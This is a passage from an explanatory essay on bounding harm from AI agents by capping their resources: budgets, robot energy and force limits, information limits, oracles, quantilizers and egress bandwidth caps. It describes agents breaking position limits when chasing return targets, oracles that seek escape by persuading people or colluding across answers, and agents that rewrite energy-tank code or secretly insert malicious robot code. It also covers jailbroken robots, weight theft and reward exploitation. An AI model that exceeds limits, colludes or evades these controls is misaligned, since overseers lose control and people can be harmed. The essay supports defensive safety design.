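Demanding targets can have a similar effect without any shortage. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, had eight models manage investments under a limit on the size of each position. None exceeded the limit when a user explicitly asked them to. When they were given only a target for returns, two of them exceeded the limit in 92% and 94% of the cases in which they acted. An operator who halves an agent's budget but leaves its target unchanged may similarly lead the agent to break limits.

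### Resources that prevent harm

Agents also need resources to avoid accidents and repair damage. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that extra resources do not necessarily increase harmful influence and can improve verification, monitoring and recovery. For the purchasing assistant, more tokens let it check an order, more time lets a colleague answer a question, and a few more dollars may buy a refundable booking.

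A cap can cause harm by stopping an agent partway through a task. An agent that runs out of tokens while moving a customer database to a new server may leave half the records in each place. With a larger cap it would have finished, and with a much smaller one it might never have started, so harm in this case rises and then falls as the cap increases.

Agents also don't necessarily drop the least important work first when resources run short. In *R³-Bench* (2026), models solved sets of problems, with one reasoning budget shared across each set. When the budget was very tight, most models missed solvable problems mainly because they had spent the budget on others. This result concerns wrong answers rather than harm, but an agent that allocates its budget badly could also leave nothing for a safety check.

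These protective uses reduce *H*, but they reduce *W* only if the agent can't divert the resources to something else. An agent given two thousand extra tokens for checking could use them to write fraudulent emails instead. An operator can avoid this by running the checks in a separate program with its own budget that the agent can't access.

### Critical mass

A simple limit on quantity works very well for fissile material, because the danger from a chain reaction is close to zero up to a certain amount and then jumps. When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which may split other nuclei. In a small lump, so many neutrons escape through the surface that the chain reaction dies out. Above the critical mass, each split causes more than one further split on average, and the reaction grows. An engineer who stays well below the critical mass removes almost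 all of this danger.

The critical mass depends on the surroundings. It is about 50 kg for a bare sphere of uranium-235, but in water, which slows the neutrons, less than 1 kg can be enough. Engineers can still set safe limits because they understand the physics and can test their calculations. They also have to keep the pieces apart, since two pieces that are safe on their own can be dangerous together.

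One proposal is to look for a similar line for computers. This would require a function that takes a machine's design, speed, memory and running time and returns whether any program on it could become an AGI that people cannot control. The Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982, is almost certainly on the safe side. Its 64 kilobytes of memory could not hold a typical adult vocabulary of 20,000 words without compression, so a program running on it is unlikely to be able to persuade people of anything. A supercomputer that performs 60 quadrillion operations a second, about three times one estimate for the human brain, is probably on the unsafe side. It is 2.4 trillion times as fast as the Commodore, so the line could fall anywhere in a very wide range.

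Nobody can yet calculate the level of resources at which an AI agent could escape. Like any upper bound on ability, that threshold has to hold for every possible program. A machine with finite memory has finitely many states, so one could in principle check them all, but 64 kilobytes of memory already allow 2<sup>524,288</sup> states. Checking the machine would also not be enough, because escape depends on the people and networks the machine can reach.

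Experience gives only weak evidence of how much computing power an AGI would need. Programmers have had the power of the Cray-1, a 1970s supercomputer, for decades without creating an AGI, but this shows only that nobody has found a suitable program. A better algorithm could change the threshold, whereas the number of neutrons a uranium nucleus releases is fixed. People can also link many permitted machines into a forbidden one, so the proposed safety margin is at least a factor of a thousand. Regulators who set compute thresholds have to choose a number without knowing how much computing power is dangerous.

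Risk may rise steeply without jumping at any particular level of resources. Sienicki and Sienicki illustrate such a rise with an S-shaped curve, which has no point at which danger begins. They have not fitted the curve to data, so an operator cannot use it to decide where to set a cap. If risk does follow such a curve, any cap below the steep part still leaves some risk, and the operator has to decide how much is acceptable.

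### Triggers

A *trigger* is a tiny input that releases something already stored in the world, whereas a critical mass is dangerous because of the amount of material in one place. A match gives off about a kilojoule of heat. In a wet forest it goes out, but in a dry one it could burn a thousand tonnes of wood and release about fifteen billion times as much energy. Limiting the agent to one match would not prevent such a fire, and how much the match burns depends on the weather.

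Stored authority works the same way. If a control system opens a dam's gates on command, the agent needs only enough resources to send the command, since the water supplies the energy. The purchasing assistant might approve a month's invoices with one word, "yes", because the finance department has already prepared the payments. A token quota low enough to prevent this would also stop the assistant from saying anything else.

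Sienicki and Sienicki note that in a sufficiently vulnerable system, one action could start a chain of failures that continues without further action by an AI. A small disruption to a critical service may therefore cause more harm than a large failure in an isolated one. They add that anyone who predicts such a cascade should identify the initial action, how the failures would spread and which barriers would have to fail. Backup equipment or an alternative supplier may stop the cascade at the first step.

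The leverage bound still holds for triggers if the operator uses the highest possible leverage, but it may be too large to be useful. The size of the store often gives a better bound. If the assistant can approve only the invoices in one queue, and those invoices never total more than $3,000, then its approvals can pay out at most $3,000 before somebody refills the queue. Kletz's small inventory principle applies here too, but the operator has to shrink the store the agent can release rather than the resources the agent holds.

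### Choosing which harm to bound

A cap may lower worst-case harm while making ordinary accidents more common, so a designer has to say which of the two the cap is meant to reduce. Suppose a smaller quota reduces an assistant's worst-case harm from $200,000 to $20,000 but raises the chance of a $500 ordering mistake from 1% to 10%, because the assistant no longer has enough tokens to check its orders. The extra mistakes cost an average of $45 per run. If the worst case is the only other harm considered, the smaller quota lowers average harm only if the chance of that worst case is more than 1 in 4,000 per run.

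For an office assistant, the chance may well be lower than that, and the designer would do better to keep the larger quota. But if the worst case would bankrupt the company, the designer may reasonably choose the smaller quota and accept the extra mistakes, even if average harm is higher.

To help estimate *H*, an operator can run the assistant a thousand times at each of several quotas and count the mistakes. These tests are little help in estimating *W*, because the worst action may never occur in any of them. Conversely, a proof that the assistant can do at most $20,000 of harm does not show how often it will order the wrong chairs.

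## Energy and force

A resource cap comes closest to giving a real upper bound on harm for robots that work beside people. Researchers can measure how much force hurts when a robot arm bumps into someone and calculate how much energy produces that force, whereas nobody can say how much harm a purchasing assistant could do with one more token. Energy also satisfies non-creation better than money does, because an arm's energy can only come from its motors, gravity or somebody pushing it. Energy is measured in joules (J), and one joule is roughly the energy it takes to lift an apple by a metre.

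### Limits based on pain

In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. It describes four ways for them to work together. Three rely on stopping the robot, keeping it at a distance or guiding it by hand. In the fourth, *power and force limiting*, the robot may hit someone, but the force of the contact is limited. The specification sets a maximum force and pressure for each region of the body.

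*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) traces these limits mainly to a University of Mainz study, which measured the pressure at which pain began in 29 parts of the body in 100 healthy adults. The study covered only slow, sustained contact. For contact shorter than half a second, the specification allows at least twice the force, because tissue tolerates a brief load better.

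Pain normally begins before injury, so a limit based on pain should also prevent injury. Zanella and colleagues note that good data on mild injuries hardly exist, since most estimates come from corpses, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents. But pain limits based on a hundred healthy adults rely on a narrow sample, and a frail person may be injured by less. ISO's specification, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), includes a note that its values will probably change in later editions.

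ISO (2025) has since moved this material into ISO 10218-2, its safety standard for industrial robot applications. The contact limits are in an "informative" annex, which offers guidance rather than requirements. Zanella and colleagues report that the values are unchanged. The revision also stops calling robots collaborative and uses the word only for applications. This makes sense, because an arm that is harmless with a foam gripper may be dangerous with a blade.

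### From force to speed

An operator can control the arm's speed before an accidental collision, but cannot directly control the force of the collision. A moving arm has kinetic energy of ½*mv*², where *v* is its speed and *m* its *effective mass*, the mass that a person would feel in a collision. An arm with an effective mass of 10 kg carries 0.31 J at 0.25 m/s and 5 J at 1 m/s, so quadrupling the speed multiplies the energy by sixteen.

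The specification treats the body as a spring. Pressing a spring of stiffness *k* with a force *F* stores *F*²/2*k* of energy. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi, 2023) gives the chest a force limit of 140 N and a stiffness of 25 N/mm, so pressing it at the limit stores 0.39 J. Doubling the force for brief contact raises the stored energy to 1.6 J, the energy limit the paper quotes for the chest.

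The body doesn't necessarily absorb all the arm's energy, because a person who is free to move recoils. If the body part has an effective mass *m*<sub>H</sub> and the robot *m*<sub>R</sub>, the tissue absorbs a share of

*m*<sub>H</sub> / (*m*<sub>R</sub> + *m*<sub>H</sub>)

at the moment of greatest compression. The specification gives the chest an effective mass of 40 kg and the forearm 2 kg. For a robot of 10 kg, this works out as follows:

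| Speed | Robot's kinetic energy | Absorbed by a free chest | Absorbed by a free forearm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.31 J | 0.25 J | 0.05 J |
| 0.63 m/s | 2 J | 1.6 J | 0.33 J |
| 1 m/s | 5 J | 4 J | 0.83 J |

A budget of 2 J, which permits about 0.63 m/s, therefore just meets the chest limit for a brief blow. If the person has their back to a wall, they cannot recoil, and the chest absorbs the full 2 J. A trapped forearm would absorb six times as much energy as a free one. For such cases, Zanella and colleagues recommend assuming that the body absorbs all the energy and using the stricter limit for sustained contact. The same robot could then move at only 0.28 m/s.

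The calculation also depends on the robot's effective mass, which varies with its posture and the direction of the blow. ISO/TS 15066 estimates it as the load plus half the mass of the moving parts. This estimate is often too high, which makes the robot needlessly slow, but it can also be too low. In *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022), the effective mass of a KUKA iiwa arm measured in collisions matched the prediction at one place and was well above it at two others. If the true effective mass were 20 kg instead of 10 kg, the arm would carry 4 J at 0.63 m/s, twice its budget.

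### Energy tanks

A robot's controller may make it push harder when something gets in its way. In *Compliant Non-Prehensile Pushing Manipulation*, Cufino, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026) consider a robot that slides a rack of test tubes across a hospital table. If a nurse holds the rack back, the error grows and the controller may keep increasing the force. To prevent this, they add an *energy tank*, a running total in the control software of how much energy the robot is still allowed to use.

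Benzi and colleagues use a tank to enforce the ISO energy limit directly:

1. The operator fills the tank with the permitted energy, plus a minimum that must always remain in it.
2. In each control cycle, which lasts a thousandth of a second in their simulation, the main controller requests a force.
3. The software multiplies this force by the arm's velocity and the length of the cycle to find how much work the motors would do.
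4. If the tank can cover the work, the motors apply the force and the software deducts the energy. Otherwise, the software scales the force down, to zero if necessary.
5. When the motors brake the arm, the software returns the energy to the tank.

Once the tank reaches its minimum, the motors cannot add more energy to the arm. The arm can still coast until friction or the brakes stop it.

Let *H* be the arm's kinetic energy, *T* the energy in the tank and *ε* the minimum. In free motion, any energy that leaves the tank goes into the arm, so *H* + *T* stays constant. At any time *t*,

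*H*(*t*) = *H*(0) + *T*(0) − *T*(*t*) ≤ *H*(0) + *T*(0) − *ε*.

In the simulation, the arm started at rest with 5.0 J in the tank, which could not drop below 3.4 J, so the arm's kinetic energy could never exceed 1.6 J. The proof does not require knowing the arm's effective mass. It also covers a person pushing the arm, because the software deducts the energy the person adds and brakes the arm if the tank is at its minimum.

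The simulated arm stayed within its 1.6 J energy limit while moving faster than 0.29 m/s, the speed limit that Benzi and colleagues calculated from the specification. But they based the speed limit on a force of 140 N and the energy limit on twice that force. Using the doubled force for both would have raised the speed limit to 0.58 m/s, so the comparison exaggerates how much faster the tank lets the arm move.

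### What the proof bounds

The inequality limits the arm's kinetic energy at each moment, not the total energy it delivers over a day. When the arm hits someone and slows down, the software credits the lost energy to the tank, although the person has absorbed it. The arm can then speed up and deliver another 1.6 J. A simpler tank that never takes energy back does limit the total. As Zanella and colleagues explain, its starting energy is the most the controller can ever deliver to the robot and its surroundings. Ordinary work will eventually empty such a tank, and whoever refills it resets the budget. Refilling a 2 J tank once a minute allows 2,880 J a day.

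The lack of a limit on total energy matters less for collisions than a similar gap would for money. Many blows well below the pain threshold probably do less harm than one blow with the same total energy, so this kind of harm needs concentrated resources. A limit on each blow can therefore be useful on its own.

Slow squeezing is a more serious gap in energy limits. An arm that gradually presses someone against a wall has almost no kinetic energy, however hard it presses. In the scheme of Benzi and colleagues, the energy tank regains the energy that goes into the person's body, so the tank does not stop the squeeze either. The operator therefore needs a separate limit on force.

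### Tanks that hold too much

Engineers first used energy tanks to guarantee *passivity*, which roughly means that a robot cannot generate an unlimited amount of energy by itself. Any finite amount of energy in the tank satisfies this definition, even if it is enough to kill someone. *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems* (2022) warns that the formal guarantee does not prevent unsafe behaviour, especially when the tank holds a lot of energy. *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* (2023) points out that the tank doesn't change the controller's commands until its energy runs out.

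Many controllers pull the arm towards its target as if by a spring, and stiffening a stretched spring adds energy to it. In an experiment in *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control* (2026), changes in stiffness added 1.75 ± 0.36 J without protection, slightly more than the chest limit for a brief blow. A method that limits the spring's movement instead of using a tank reduced this to 0.016 J, most of which may be sensor noise. With a tank that still had energy to spare, the stiffness changed at once and the arm moved fast.

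People can also supply the energy. If someone pulls a robot away from the surface it is pressing on, the controller may accelerate the arm back towards the surface before its tank runs out. *Interactive Force-Impedance Control* (Shao, Endo and colleagues, 2025) adds a second, much smaller compartment to the tank, holding about 0.1 J. This compartment empties quickly when a person moves the arm with more than 0.03 W, and the controller then gradually stops pressing. It refills after the person lets go.

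A limit on total energy still allows a sudden burst, so some designs also limit power. The controller in *Design of an Energy-Aware Cartesian Impedance Controller for Collaborative Disassembly* (2023), for example, limits how much energy the robot's task can drain from its energy tank. Zanella and colleagues describe another recent design that can strictly limit either energy or power, but not both at once, so it is harder to check against the ISO limits.

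### Sharp tools and lifted loads

Even an exact limit on energy limits harm only for a particular shape of contact. A force of 140 N spread over 1 cm² gives a pressure of 140 N/cm², but the same force on a tip of 1 mm² gives 14,000 N/cm². Zanella and colleagues give the example of a needle, which causes sharp pain at an energy where a foam ball may cause none. The harm a given amount of energy can do therefore depends on what the robot is holding, and an operator who calculates a limit for a padded gripper has to recalculate it if the robot can pick up a screwdriver.

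Lifting a 5 kg load by one metre stores 49 J, about 25 times the 2 J budget. If the robot drops the load, gravity supplies the energy of the impact. The proof by Benzi and colleagues does not cover this, because it concerns kinetic energy in a model that leaves out gravity. *Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) presents a controller that limits kinetic and potential energy together, with tests in simulation and on a real robot. But if the 2 J budget included lifting, the robot could raise the load by only 4 cm. A useful lifting robot needs a larger budget, and its operator has to prevent drops by other means, such as brakes that hold when the power fails.

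The robot can also release energy stored elsewhere, for example by pressing the start button of a hydraulic press.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping a robot when its energy budget runs out is safe only if the robot is safe when stationary. Zanella and colleagues remark that one could trivially satisfy the safety standards by leaving the robot switched off. But a care robot that runs out of energy while lifting someone out of bed may leave the person hanging, or drop them if its motors were holding the weight. A smaller budget makes this more likely.

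An operator could reserve enough energy to lower the person safely and let only a separate controller use it, but someone would have to work out how much energy each patient and posture requires. ISO (2025) also excludes settings that the public or non-working adults can access, which seems to rule out most care homes. Perlo, Robev and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Embodied AI* that existing rules for robots do not suit highly autonomous machines that continue to learn.

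### Limits that the robot's code cannot change

Perlo and colleagues also report that people can "jailbreak" robots controlled by language models, using prompts that get around the model's safety training. Researchers have shown that such attacks could make robots deliberately collide with people. An energy limit protects against such attacks only if the model cannot change it. An energy tank is software, so an AI that can rewrite the control code can fill the tank with any amount of energy. It could also change a setting such as the nearest body part. Switching this from chest to shoulder raises the energy limit used by Benzi and colleagues from 1.6 J to 2.5 J.

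Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, address this problem in a trial safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Their imaginary company, RobotCorp, makes robots that work beside people and wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' code. The safety case has to allow for the possibility that the agent secretly tries to cause harm. One part of it makes three claims about the robot itself:

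- The hardware has physical output limits that the agent's code cannot override.
- The agent cannot write to safety-critical settings.
- A monitoring system that does not depend on the robot's software can respond when something goes wrong.

If these claims are true, the robots can do only limited harm even when reviewers miss malicious code. This would also protect people from robots that RobotCorp has already sold, whereas suspending the agent does nothing about code already inside them. The company's target is for three months of using the agent to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a death, more than one casualty or a loss above $10 million.

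The safety case does not show that RobotCorp could meet this target. It lists no evidence for the three physical claims, and no one has yet gathered the evidence for its new checks on the agent's code. During the trial, Barrett and colleagues changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more safety work. They do not specify a limit in joules or newtons, which would depend on the robot's task and tools.

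The most reliable approach is to make a robot too weak to hurt anyone, which is similar to Kletz's approach of keeping chemical inventories small. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218-1, the companion standard for robot manufacturers, creates a separate class for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard and sets less demanding requirements for their control systems. Most industrial robots are too strong to qualify, so their safety still depends on something that controls or stops them.

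## Information

Limits on energy and force are of little use for the purchasing assistant, which does nearly all its work by reading and writing. Its operator can instead limit the information it learns, for example by keeping personnel files off its network, or the information it sends out, perhaps by letting it answer only yes or no. The operator can also limit how selectively it chooses, because an assistant that searches a million offers for the lowest price is likely to pick a fraudulent one. The operator can measure all three in bits, but a cap of ten bits means something different in each case.

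### What the agent learns

A sprinkler on a timer waters the lawn whether or not it is raining. Engineers call this open-loop control. A sprinkler with a moisture sensor uses feedback, which means it measures the system before acting on it. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Touchette and Lloyd proved a limit on how much the measurement can help.

Let *X* be the state of the system before the controller acts, *X*′ the state afterwards and *C* the action it chooses. Successful control lowers the entropy, because the system ends up in one of a few predictable states wherever it started. If feedback control lowers the entropy by Δ*H*<sub>closed</sub> = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*′), then

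Δ*H*<sub>closed</sub> ≤ Δ*H*<sub>open</sub> + *I*(*X*; *C*).

Here Δ*H*<sub>open</sub> is the largest reduction in entropy the controller could achieve without measuring anything, and *I*(*X*; *C*) is the information it has about the system when it acts. Each bit of information therefore lets the controller reduce the entropy by at most one more bit.

Their example is in effect a switch that is equally likely to be on or off, which the controller can flip or leave alone. If the controller can't observe the switch, the result is still equally likely to be on or off, so Δ*H*<sub>open</sub> is zero. If it can observe the switch, it has one bit of information and can make sure the switch always ends up off, which removes the one bit of entropy. With a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, the controller has only 0.53 bits of information, and the switch ends up off 90% of the time.

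The bound holds because a controller that has taken a reading is an open-loop controller facing a narrower range of possible states. The reading reduces the uncertainty by *I*(*X*; *C*) on average, and the action can reduce it by at most Δ*H*<sub>open</sub> more. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* makes explicit that Δ*H*<sub>open</sub> has to be the maximum over all starting distributions, because the reading changes which states are likely.

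The theorem covers a single action. It can be extended to longer runs by adding up the information the controller has at each step, but *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the resulting version "very weak". That version guarantees only that some strategy stays within the limit. Other strategies may exceed it, because the sum leaves out what the controller remembers from earlier measurements. The theorem's most useful form therefore does not cover an agent that reads and acts thousands of times.

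### Why a limit on control is not a limit on harm

Many harmful acts require no information about the system they damage. An agent that overwrites a disk with zeros removes all the disk's entropy without reading any files. In the theorem, this destruction is part of Δ*H*<sub>open</sub>, which a cap on learning doesn't affect.

Entropy also doesn't depend on what the states mean. Suppose a control room has two unlabelled buttons, one for the lights and one that shuts off a hospital's oxygen. A malicious agent that presses one at random shuts off the oxygen half the time, and with one bit of information it can do so every time. The same bit lets a well-meaning agent avoid shutting it off by accident. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) notes that Delvenne and Sandberg have extended the theorem from entropy to convex cost functions, but to use this, an operator would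 have to show that the harm can be expressed as such a function.

Limiting how much an agent can learn does limit the harm it can do if it has to guess a secret to do that harm. Suppose a phone locks permanently after one wrong PIN, and all 10,000 PINs are equally likely. If the agent receives an *n*-bit message about the PIN, there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible messages, and each leads it to one guess. It can therefore guess correctly for at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> of the PINs, so its chance of success is at most 2<sup>*n*</sup>/10,000. For a three-bit message, this limit is 0.08%.

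If the phone permits a hundred guesses, the limit is a hundred times higher. It is also higher if people choose predictable PINs such as 1234, which a language model will have learned about in training. Restricting what an agent reads while it works does not remove what it learned in training, and that knowledge is part of its accessible resources.

### A short list of answers

An *oracle* is an AI that can only answer questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it would get its highest possible reward by escaping, and that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it. Under these assumptions, an oracle that can write anything will write that answer.

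A *low-bandwidth oracle* has to choose from a fixed list of permitted answers. With *n* bits it can choose among 2<sup>*n*</sup> answers, so one bit allows yes or no, and five bits allow 32 answers. If no answer on the list leads to escape, the oracle's best remaining option is to earn its reward by answering well.

The worst-case harm is the harm from the worst answer on the list, so every answer has to be tolerable. The number of bits matters mainly because people can check a short list. They can read 32 answers and consider what would follow from each, but they can't do this for every possible 50-token email, because a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could write 10<sup>250</sup> of them.

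Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. This is riskier than reading the list, because the danger of a message depends on the question it answers. "Yes" is harmless in reply to "Will it rain tomorrow?" but not in reply to "Is this bridge safe to reopen?"

An oracle's answer can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose an oracle must predict which of 32 companies' shares will rise most next week, and its reward depends on the rank of the company it names. If investors see the answer, they may buy that company's shares and push up the price. The oracle then has a reason to name whichever company its answer can push to the top. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) counts such effects among the basic problems with oracles. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions whose best answer is the same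 whether or not anyone hears it.

Their other design, the *counterfactual oracle*, can give answers of any length. It earns a reward only on the rare occasions when a machine hides its answer from everyone and scores it against what happens, so it gains nothing by manipulating its readers. In a test with 26 imaginary companies, a small neural network learned to predict almost perfectly the profits the companies would make if nobody saw the forecasts. Its published forecasts were less accurate because publication changed the profits. For example, a company that would otherwise have made 6 made 7.8 after the network predicted 6.

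### Safe answers that combine badly

Suppose an operator considers any message of up to five bits safe but has a question with 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits. The operator might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. Each oracle then has a list of 32 safe answers, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations. If neither oracle receives its reward until both have answered, they could each supply half of a dangerous message.

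Armstrong and O'Rourke consider the procedure safe if the operator can verify the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before consulting the second. The same problem arises when a single oracle answers several questions, because an oracle that cares about later rewards could spread a message over many answers. Its reward therefore has to depend only on its next answer.

An oracle that gives 200 five-bit answers in a day sends 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of ordinary text, so the operator has to limit the number of questions as well as the length of each answer.

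The requirement to verify each answer also restricts what people can ask. If an oracle recommends a research project, it may be hard to tell afterwards whether another would have done better. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the recommended project alongside one chosen at random and rewarding the oracle according to the difference in their results. The operator can then learn something from the answer without knowing how to define a good project in advance, but has to pay for two projects.

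### Limits on outgoing data

A cap on output can also protect something too large to send quickly. The *weights* of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Suppose they take up one terabyte (1 TB), or a million megabytes:

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send 1 TB | Most data sent in a day |
|---|---|---|
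| 1 MB/s | 12 days | 86 GB |
| 100 kB/s | 116 days | 8.6 GB |
| 10 kB/s | 3.2 years | 0.86 GB |

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in May 2025 that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold its models' weights. The announcement gives no figure for the limit. The company's security systems can detect and block unusual traffic. Anthropic expects eventually to make the limits low enough that it would be very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed, even for an attacker who had otherwise compromised much of its network.

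This is a rate cap, and like the thin tube in Kletz's chemical plant, it mainly gives people time to respond. At 10 kB/s, sending 1 TB takes about three years if the limit covers all outgoing data. But the limit can't be lower than the traffic the company needs for its work. A service that streams text to a thousand customers at once, at 50 words a second each, sends roughly 300 kB/s, enough to send 1 TB in 39 days.

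This protection depends entirely on the size of the file. At 10 kB/s, sending out a 50 MB personnel database takes less than an hour and a half, and sending out a password takes about a millisecond. A limit that works well against the theft of model weights, whether by a person or by the model itself, therefore does almost nothing to protect smaller secrets.

An air gap, which disconnects the computers from all outside networks, reduces the network limit to zero. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company doubted in May 2026 that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes, mainly to measure how much productivity it would lose, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had put less work into the corresponding physical security. For the model to be useful, people still have to carry its answers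 across the air gap, so what they carry also needs some limit.

### Choosing from the top fraction

An agent that always takes the highest-scoring option may find one that scores well only because the score leaves something out. For example, the cheapest chairs on the internet may come from a company that takes the money and never delivers. Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* limits how strongly an agent selects for a high score. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, describes the design.

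A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution *P*, such as the orders that experienced buyers would place, weighted by how likely they are to place them. It then works as follows:

1. Rank the possible actions by their expected score.
2. Keep the best fraction *q* of the distribution, for example the top 1%.
3. Choose an action from that fraction at random, in proportion to its probability under *P*.

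Because the quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction, the actions that remain become up to 1/*q* times as likely. If *Q*(*a*) is the probability that it chooses action *a*, then *Q*(*a*) ≤ *P*(*a*)/*q*. Let *c*(*a*) be the cost of each action, which nobody needs to know but which can't be negative. Then

expected cost = Σ *Q*(*a*) × *c*(*a*) ≤ Σ *P*(*a*) × *c*(*a*)/*q* = (1/*q*) × the expected cost under *P*.

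Suppose one in a million of the buyers' orders would bankrupt the office. With *q* = 1/1000, the chance that the quantilizer places such an order is at most one in a thousand. The chance is exactly one in a thousand if all the ruinous orders are among the top-scoring thousandth. An agent that maximised the score would always place a ruinous order if one scored highest.

No other rule with the same guarantee does better than a quantilizer. To keep the expected cost within 1/*q* times the original for every possible cost function, a rule can't choose any action *a* with probability above *P*(*a*)/*q*, since all the cost might come from that action. A quantilizer gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as this limit allows.

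The guarantee limits average harm but not worst-case harm. A quantilizer can still choose any high-scoring action in the trusted distribution, however harmful. A smaller *q* can make harmful actions more likely, but it doesn't add new ones.

### Making the limit enforceable

LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. An agent told to choose at random might not do so. But an operator can enforce a similar limit by having a separate program draw 1,024 options from the trusted distribution and letting the agent return only the number of the one it prefers.

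This works even if the agent tries to do harm. Whichever option it chooses, the harm is at most the total harm of all 1,024 options, which averages 1,024 times the expected harm of one option drawn from *P*. If one option in a million is disastrous, the chance that the list contains one is about one in a thousand.

The agent is a low-bandwidth oracle that gives a ten-bit answer to choose from a list nobody has read, so the operator relies on the source of the list. Each further bit doubles both the number of options and the bound on the risk. By twenty bits, the bound exceeds 1 and no longer limits the risk.

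### Many decisions

An office assistant makes many decisions, so a risk of one in a thousand that may be acceptable once adds up. After a thousand independent decisions, each with that risk, the chance of at least one ruinous order is 63%. At the buyers' original risk of one in a million, it would have been about one in a thousand.

The risk is greater when harm comes from a combination of decisions. Suppose an agent makes two decisions and takes each from the top eighth of the distribution. Only one in 64 of the buyers' own pairs of decisions would have both in the top eighth, so if only such pairs cause harm, the agent multiplies the expected harm by 64 rather than eight. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

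One remedy is to apply the limit once, to a complete plan. The agent ranks whole sequences of decisions and chooses from the top eighth, so the expected harm rises at most eightfold however long the plan is. But that leaves only three bits of selection for the whole plan, and the agent may perform little better than the buyers. Limiting each decision separately makes the agent more useful, but the 1/*q* guarantee then covers the total harm only if the harms from each decision add up, as the prices of chairs do. It fails for harms that depend on a combination of decisions, such as switching off an alarm and then unlocking a door.

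### Whether the trusted distribution is safe

The bound is a multiple of the risk that a buyer's order would be ruinous, so an operator has to know that risk to use the bound. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a million of the buyers' orders would be ruinous, the operator needs about three million examples without a ruinous order. For the bound to keep the quantilizer's risk below one in a million at *q* = 1/1000, the risk in the buyers' orders has to be below one in a billion, which takes about three billion such examples to show.

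Ordinary behaviour may also be dangerous. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. For example, surgeons accept a 2% risk of death for an operation that saves many more patients than it kills. A quantilizer with *q* = 1/10 that imitates surgeons could in principle choose operations with a 20% risk, and if its score measures the benefits badly, the patients may not benefit.

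The distribution must also contain some variety. If a model predicts with near certainty what a buyer would order, the top tenth of its predictions is that same order, and the quantilizer has nothing to choose from. An inaccurate model offers more variety, but some of it comes from the model's mistakes, and selecting for a high score may favour those mistakes.

### Limits on average divergence

When developers train a language model on human feedback, they usually penalise it for moving too far from an earlier version, known as the base policy. The usual measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

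*D* = Σ *Q*(*a*) × log<sub>2</sub>(*Q*(*a*)/*P*(*a*)),

where *P* now gives the base policy's probabilities and *Q* those of the trained model. A quantilizer with *q* = 1/1024 has a divergence of at most ten bits. But a limit of ten bits on the divergence is much weaker than a quantilizer, because it restricts only the average of the logarithm. The model can make one rare action vastly more likely if it changes little else.

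For a disaster with a base risk of one in a million, the difference is large:

| Limit | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|
| No action more than 1,024 times as likely as before | 0.1% |
| KL divergence of at most ten bits | 55% |

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors in a training reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but less rare than under a normal distribution, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while diverging little from the base policy and being no more useful. The reward models they measured appeared not to have such errors, so the result is mainly a warning about future rewards.

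*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) identifies a problem with the base policy itself, which in practice is a prediction of what people would do. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor must give some probability to many kinds of behaviour, including kinds that no trusted person would choose. A capable agent can bring about such a situation and then behave in a way that people never would, while its measured divergence from the base policy stays small. Current systems are too weak to show exactly this failure, though an experiment in fine-tuning a language model suggested that the theory may be relevant in practice. The proposed remedy, still theoretical, is a more cautious imitator that avoids an action whenever it is unsure whether the trusted person would take it.

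## Compute

A phone that locks after one wrong PIN limits how often an agent can guess. If the agent has copied an encrypted file, only its computing power, or *compute*, limits its guessing. Limiting compute can be enough to protect the file if the key is long. A 128-bit key has 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. At 10<sup>20</sup> guesses a second, an agent would need about 100 billion years to try them all, so it would have about a 1 in 100 billion chance of finding a randomly chosen key in a single year. At the same speed, it would find a 56-bit key, the length used in the US government's 1977 Data Encryption Standard, in under a millisecond.

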